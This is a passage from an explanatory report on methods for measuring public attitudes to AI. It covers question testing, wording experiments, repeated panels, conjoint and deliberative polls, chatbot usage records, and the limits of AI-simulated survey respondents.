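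Discounting a figure also doesn't make it evidence for the other side. If 70% of an opt-in sample support a bill after reading a fair description, allowing for an error of 12 points either way gives a range of 58% to 82%. An opponent can reasonably say that the majority may be smaller than reported, but would need another survey to claim that most voters oppose the bill.

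## How to measure public attitudes to AI better

Pollsters can prevent many errors by changing how they collect answers, whereas an aide can only discount errors afterwards. Most of the methods are decades old, and researchers have already tried them in surveys about AI.

### Testing questions before asking them

The cheapest way to improve a survey is to test how people understand its questions before running it. In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks someone to read the question aloud, restate it in their own words and explain how they chose an answer. This catches misunderstandings, which neither weighting nor a larger sample can fix.

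In *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools*, Paradis, Murillo and colleagues (2025) tested questions about AI on Google software engineers, nine in one round and eight in another. Some of the questions came from published surveys, and the engineers struggled with those that were vague or asked two things at once. The researchers dropped one question, added one and rewrote several others.

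Interviews on this scale require little more than staff time. If 20% of people misread a question, there is an 87% chance that at least one of nine interviewees will misread it (1 − 0.8⁹). If only 5% misread it, the chance is 37%, so a few interviews can easily miss a less common problem. Google's engineers know more about AI than most people, so a question that is clear to them may still confuse the public. By interviewing a dozen teenagers, Common Sense Media might have learned whether "AI companion" made them think of homework help.

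AI programs can now conduct longer interviews with large numbers of real people. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports that such interviews brought out arguments and reasoning that a standard questionnaire missed. Spoken and typed interviews produced different kinds of answers, so researchers should be careful about combining them.

### Building in wording experiments

Any pollster can build a split-ballot experiment into a survey, as Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did with "AI" and "robots". The main drawback is lower precision. If a pollster splits 1,000 people in half, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is 6.2 points. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 5-point effect, a pollster would need about 1,570 people in each half. An effect as large as the 49-point gap between the polls on SB 1047 would be detectable with 50 people in each half.

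The experiment doesn't show which wording is right, so the pollster should publish both results. Such experiments could also help settle political arguments. AIPI and a critic of SB 1047 agreed on a single wording, but opponents who can't agree could each write a version and put each one to a random half of the same sample.

### Asking the same people again

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked mostly the same people the same core questions about AI in February–March and June–July 2026. Comparing the two full samples shows that opposition to new local data centers rose by 11.8 points, with a 95% range of 6.9 to 16.6. Comparing each person's second answer with their first gives a rise of 12.5 points, with a narrower range of 9.0 to 16.1.

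The second range is narrower because people's lasting differences, such as a general suspicion of technology, affect both of their answers and cancel out. If each survey has a standard error of s and people's two answers have a correlation of r, the standard error of the change is

s × √(2(1 − r))

When the same people are interviewed twice, a correlation of 0.5 between their first and second answers makes the error in the measured change 29% smaller than with separate samples, where the correlation is zero. Two separate samples would have to be nearly twice as large to match the precision that Annenberg got from repeated interviews.

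In Annenberg's second survey, the share of adults who said they had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who said they hadn't used it at all rose from 16% to 21%. Both changes are larger than chance would usually produce. School holidays may have played a part, or people may have become less willing to say they use AI. Repeating the question each spring and summer would help show whether the drop is seasonal or lasting.

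Random-sample panels are expensive to recruit and run. Pew Research Center pays its panelists an average of $11 per survey. At that rate, 1,320 interviews would cost about $14,500 in payments alone. Answering the same questions repeatedly may also make panelists more attentive to AI. Repeating questions gives a better measure of how attitudes change, but it doesn't make estimates of how many people hold a view at any one time more accurate.

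### Choosing between whole policies

A poll about a single bill can't show which parts of it people like. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between policies that differ in several features, and researchers work out how much each feature affects their choices.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. Because there were eight possible proposals, the results depend less on any one description than those of the SB 1047 polls did. Choosing between proposals also meant that people had to give something up, which they don't when they rate policies one at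 a time.

Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 points. The other two features each made a difference of only about 3 points. Safety was ahead in every country, although in China the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, while Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

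The 12 points don't prove that most people prefer safety. Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik showed in 2022 that a feature most people dislike can come out ahead in a conjoint experiment if the minority who like it care more. Suppose 40% of people always choose safety. The other 60% prefer innovation but care more about who is in charge and whether the rules are international, so they choose by innovation only when two proposals match on both. Safety would come out 12 or 13 points ahead. This is an extreme example, and Lundgren and Tallberg also found higher ratings for safety when people judged each proposal separately. Asking people directly about safety and innovation would be a useful further check.

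Conjoint experiments need large samples and patient respondents. This one used panels from Dynata, which also supplied the Melbourne and KPMG survey, though it set quotas for education as well as for age and gender. Its proposals were hypothetical, and none mentioned a price.

### Opinion before and after discussion

A deliberative poll measures what people think once they have had time to learn about a subject. Researchers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in the 1980s. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), average opinions often change substantially and participants' knowledge improves.

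The method deals with non-attitudes by letting researchers see how many people have no view at the start. In three events that *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examines, participants took the first survey before any briefing, and either answered on a scale from 0 to 10 or chose "no opinion".

Several deliberative polls have dealt with AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes one on chatbots, organized with Meta, which had 1,545 participants in four countries. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes another, from October 2025, on a Colorado law about AI systems that make decisions in areas such as housing and healthcare. This poll had 202 participants from across the United States and a control group of 273. If, for example, opinion changes by 10 points among participants and by 4 in the control group, the discussions probably account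 for only 6 of the 10 points.

Deliberation is expensive, so samples are often small. With 202 participants and 273 controls, the margin of error on the difference between the groups' final answers is about 9 points. For the separate Colorado sample, with 52 participants and 67 controls, it is about 18 points, so only a very large effect would be detectable. Comparing each person's final answers with their initial ones would narrow both margins.

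The organizers also decide what people discuss. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports on a November 2025 forum about AI agents, with 503 participants from the United States and India. Participants were wary of using agents for medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if the agent had to get approval before finalizing an action. Academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials for balance, but six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in the project. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. These questions leave little room for the view that companies shouldn't build agents at all.

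*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that even a perfectly balanced deliberative poll describes a hypothetical public. Such a poll can show a legislator where opinion might go after a thorough debate, but most voters will never take part in such a debate.

### Records of what people do

Surveys about AI companionship depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Chatbot companies can count what their users do, and two of the largest have published results.

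Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. To protect privacy, an AI program sorted the conversations. It classed 2.9% as "affective", meaning people were seeking something personal, such as relationship advice, counseling or company. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%.

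OpenAI's figures are also low. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified about 1.1 million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of them, and games and role play for 0.4%. But ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and 1.9% of that is about 50 million.

Both studies help correct impressions from social media. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders, who collected examples from sites such as Reddit and put therapy and companionship first. People are more likely to post about falling in love with a chatbot than about asking one to shorten an email.

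#### Conversations and people

Tom's Guide's *New study reveals how many people are using AI for companionship* reported Anthropic's results under a headline about people, but Anthropic had counted conversations. The two shares can be very different. Imagine two chatbots, each with 1,000 users, of whom 20 are heavy users:

| | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 980 ordinary users | 10 chats each, none for companionship | 10 chats each; 196 people have one chat for companionship |
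| 20 heavy users | 100 chats each, all for companionship | 500 chats each, all for work |
| All chats | 11,800 | 19,800 |
| Companionship chats | 2,000 (17%) | 196 (1%) |
| People who use it for companionship | 20 (2%) | 196 (20%) |

The first chatbot has far more companionship chats, but the second has nearly ten times as many people who use it for companionship. Claude is probably more like the second, since most people use it mainly for work. If 5% of its users had two companionship chats a month, and the average user had 20 chats a month in total, companionship would make up 0.5% of chats. Anthropic's results are therefore compatible with Pew's finding that 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship.

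Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports at most 1.15 conversations per user in any affective category, and concludes that a few heavy users did not drive the results. The figure supports that conclusion only if the company sampled a large enough share of all conversations. If it sampled one in 1,000, someone with 100 companionship chats would usually appear once or not at all, but such people could account for most of the category.

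A later study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), came closer to counting people. It started with a million conversations and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. About 6% of these sought personal guidance. But this isn't the share of users who ever ask for guidance, because the study looks at only one chat per user. Someone who asks for guidance in one chat out of 20 has only a 5% chance of being counted as seeking it.

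#### Who and what the records miss

Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who said they were under 18, users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, anyone who wasn't logged in, and deleted conversations. These are sensible privacy rules, but people may be especially likely to delete intimate conversations, and the data can't be used to test claims about teenagers. The researchers also drew only one message from each sampled conversation, so a romantic exchange of 200 messages seems to have counted no more than a single question about cooking.

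Classifying conversations adds another source of error. In a test of 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, human reviewers agreed with Anthropic's program on the type of conversation 84% of the time. A hundred typical conversations would include, on average, less than one for companionship or roleplay, so a test of this size probably can't show how many the program missed. False positives can also inflate the figures for rare uses, just as bogus respondents inflate rare behavior in surveys. If the program wrongly put 0.2% of ordinary chats in a category whose true share was 0.2%, the published share would be about double the real one.

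The biggest gap is dedicated companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic roleplay, and warns that platforms built for companionship may show very different patterns. Companies also choose what to release, and a company that sells a general-purpose assistant has a reason to publish evidence that emotional dependence is rare. Anthropic and OpenAI published the instructions they gave their classifiers, so outsiders can examine the definitions but not the private conversations.

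Researchers could get around some of these problems by asking members of a random-sample panel to share their chat histories. Comparing the histories with the same people's survey answers would show how many of those who had romantic chats denied it. People with the most to hide would probably refuse, so researchers should also check whether those who refused answered the survey differently from those who agreed.

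### AI programs in place of respondents

Some companies have stopped surveying people and use AI models instead, a method called "silicon sampling". A researcher describes a person to a model, for example a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio, and asks it to answer a survey as that person would. This costs far less than interviewing people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the optimism about the method to a study by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, in which a model reproduced broad patterns in American political surveys.

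Tests on attitudes to AI have been less encouraging. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) gave four AI models detailed profiles of people who had taken a 2024 European survey on AI and work, and had the models answer as those people. The correlation between the models' answers and the real ones was 0.29 to 0.40, depending on the model and subject. Ordinary statistical models trained on other respondents' answers reached 0.46 to 0.54. All four AI models were also too negative about specific uses of AI at work, by 0.3 to 0.7 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

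D'Ecclesiis and colleagues are cautiously positive, because some of the simulated samples kept age and education groups in the right order even when individual answers were wrong. That might be good enough for a researcher testing a questionnaire, but it would not be for a legislator who wants to know what share of voters support a bill.

Other tests check whether the simulated people are realistic as a group. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) reports that none of the AI models tested matched the range of real respondents on either of two surveys. In the main tests, they did worse than a crude method that picks each answer independently of the others. Comparing results one question at a time hides this failure. Pew Research Center, which interviews only real people for its reports, says AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

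Simulated discussion hasn't solved the problem. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tried to recreate a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The researchers built their AI agents from real survey records, but the agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed.

Opinion on new subjects is the hardest for a language model to simulate, because the model learns from text written before its training ended. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites an argument that the most fundamental barrier is simulating people in situations that the training data barely cover. Attitudes to AI often involve such situations. For example, the training data of a model trained before 2026 couldn't include that year's jump in opposition to local data centers. A model may do well on an older poll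 partly because its training data included the results. It may also produce a coherent opinion for someone who has none.

Models will probably get better at this, but researchers will still need to interview people to find out whether the simulations are right.

### Six questions on relationships, trust and risk

The questions below apply these lessons to the subjects where published figures disagree most. A pollster should first test them in interviews, then put them to a random-sample panel and repeat them unchanged.

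| Subject | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Salience | What is the most important problem facing the country today? | Open; asked before any mention of AI |
| 2. Use | In the past 30 days, on how many days did you use an AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Character.AI? | None; 1–5; 6–20; more than 20; not sure |
| 3. Relationships | In the past 30 days, have you: (a) talked with an AI chatbot because you wanted company; (b) exchanged romantic or sexual messages with an AI chatbot; (c) had an AI chatbot that you considered your romantic partner; (d) worked aboard a space station? | Yes, no or prefer not to say for each, in random order |
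| 4. Trust | Think of the last time in the past 30 days that an AI chatbot gave you information for a decision. What did you do? | Used it without checking; checked it and then used it; did not use it; this has not happened; not sure |
| 5. Risk | Over the next 10 years, do you expect the effect of AI on [the country / your own life] to be mostly good, mostly bad or equally good and bad? | The three answers, or not sure; random halves see each version |
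| 6. Policy | Which would you prefer for AI more powerful than today's? | No new rules; required safety tests before release; a ban until researchers show it is safe; a permanent ban; not sure |

The third question separates company, romantic messages and a relationship, which Vantage Point combined in its 28% figure. Its last part, about the space station, is a trap question, so the share who say yes to it roughly measures the false "yes" answers in the other parts. If 12% say yes to romantic messages and 8% say yes to the space station, the true figure for romantic messages is probably nearer 4%.

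The fourth question asks what people did rather than how much they trust AI, and the sixth asks them to choose between policies. Surveys that cover several countries could add anchoring vignettes to correct for differences in how people use rating scales. Measuring rare behavior also requires a large sample. If 3% of adults have exchanged romantic messages with a chatbot in the past month, a survey of 1,000 will include only about 30, too few to compare men with women or young with old.

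### What every report should publish

AAPOR's code of ethics already asks its members to disclose most of what readers need, and the organizations in its Transparency Initiative pledge to do so routinely. A report on attitudes to AI should give:

- who paid for the survey, who conducted it and when;
- the exact wording of each question, including any definition of AI, the answer options and the questions that came before it;
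- the population, how people entered the sample, how many took part, and the response rate if there is one;
- how the pollster weighted the results, and the margin of error with its assumptions;
- how many respondents the pollster removed and why, with the main results before and after;
- the share who chose "not sure" or gave no answer.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center does much of this in a 15-page document. It prints each question with the full set of answers and the size of every subgroup, and its percentages include people who weren't sure. It also reports a design effect of 1.67, which measures how much weighting increases chance error. A reader can check Annenberg's reported margin of error of 3.5 points by multiplying the simple margin for 1,320 people, 2.7 points, by the square root of 1.67.

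Companies that publish usage records should say whether they counted messages, conversations or people, which users they left out, and how often their classifier was wrong in each category. Most usefully, they could publish the share of users who had at least one companionship conversation in a month, and the share who had one on most days. They could calculate both without anyone reading a conversation.
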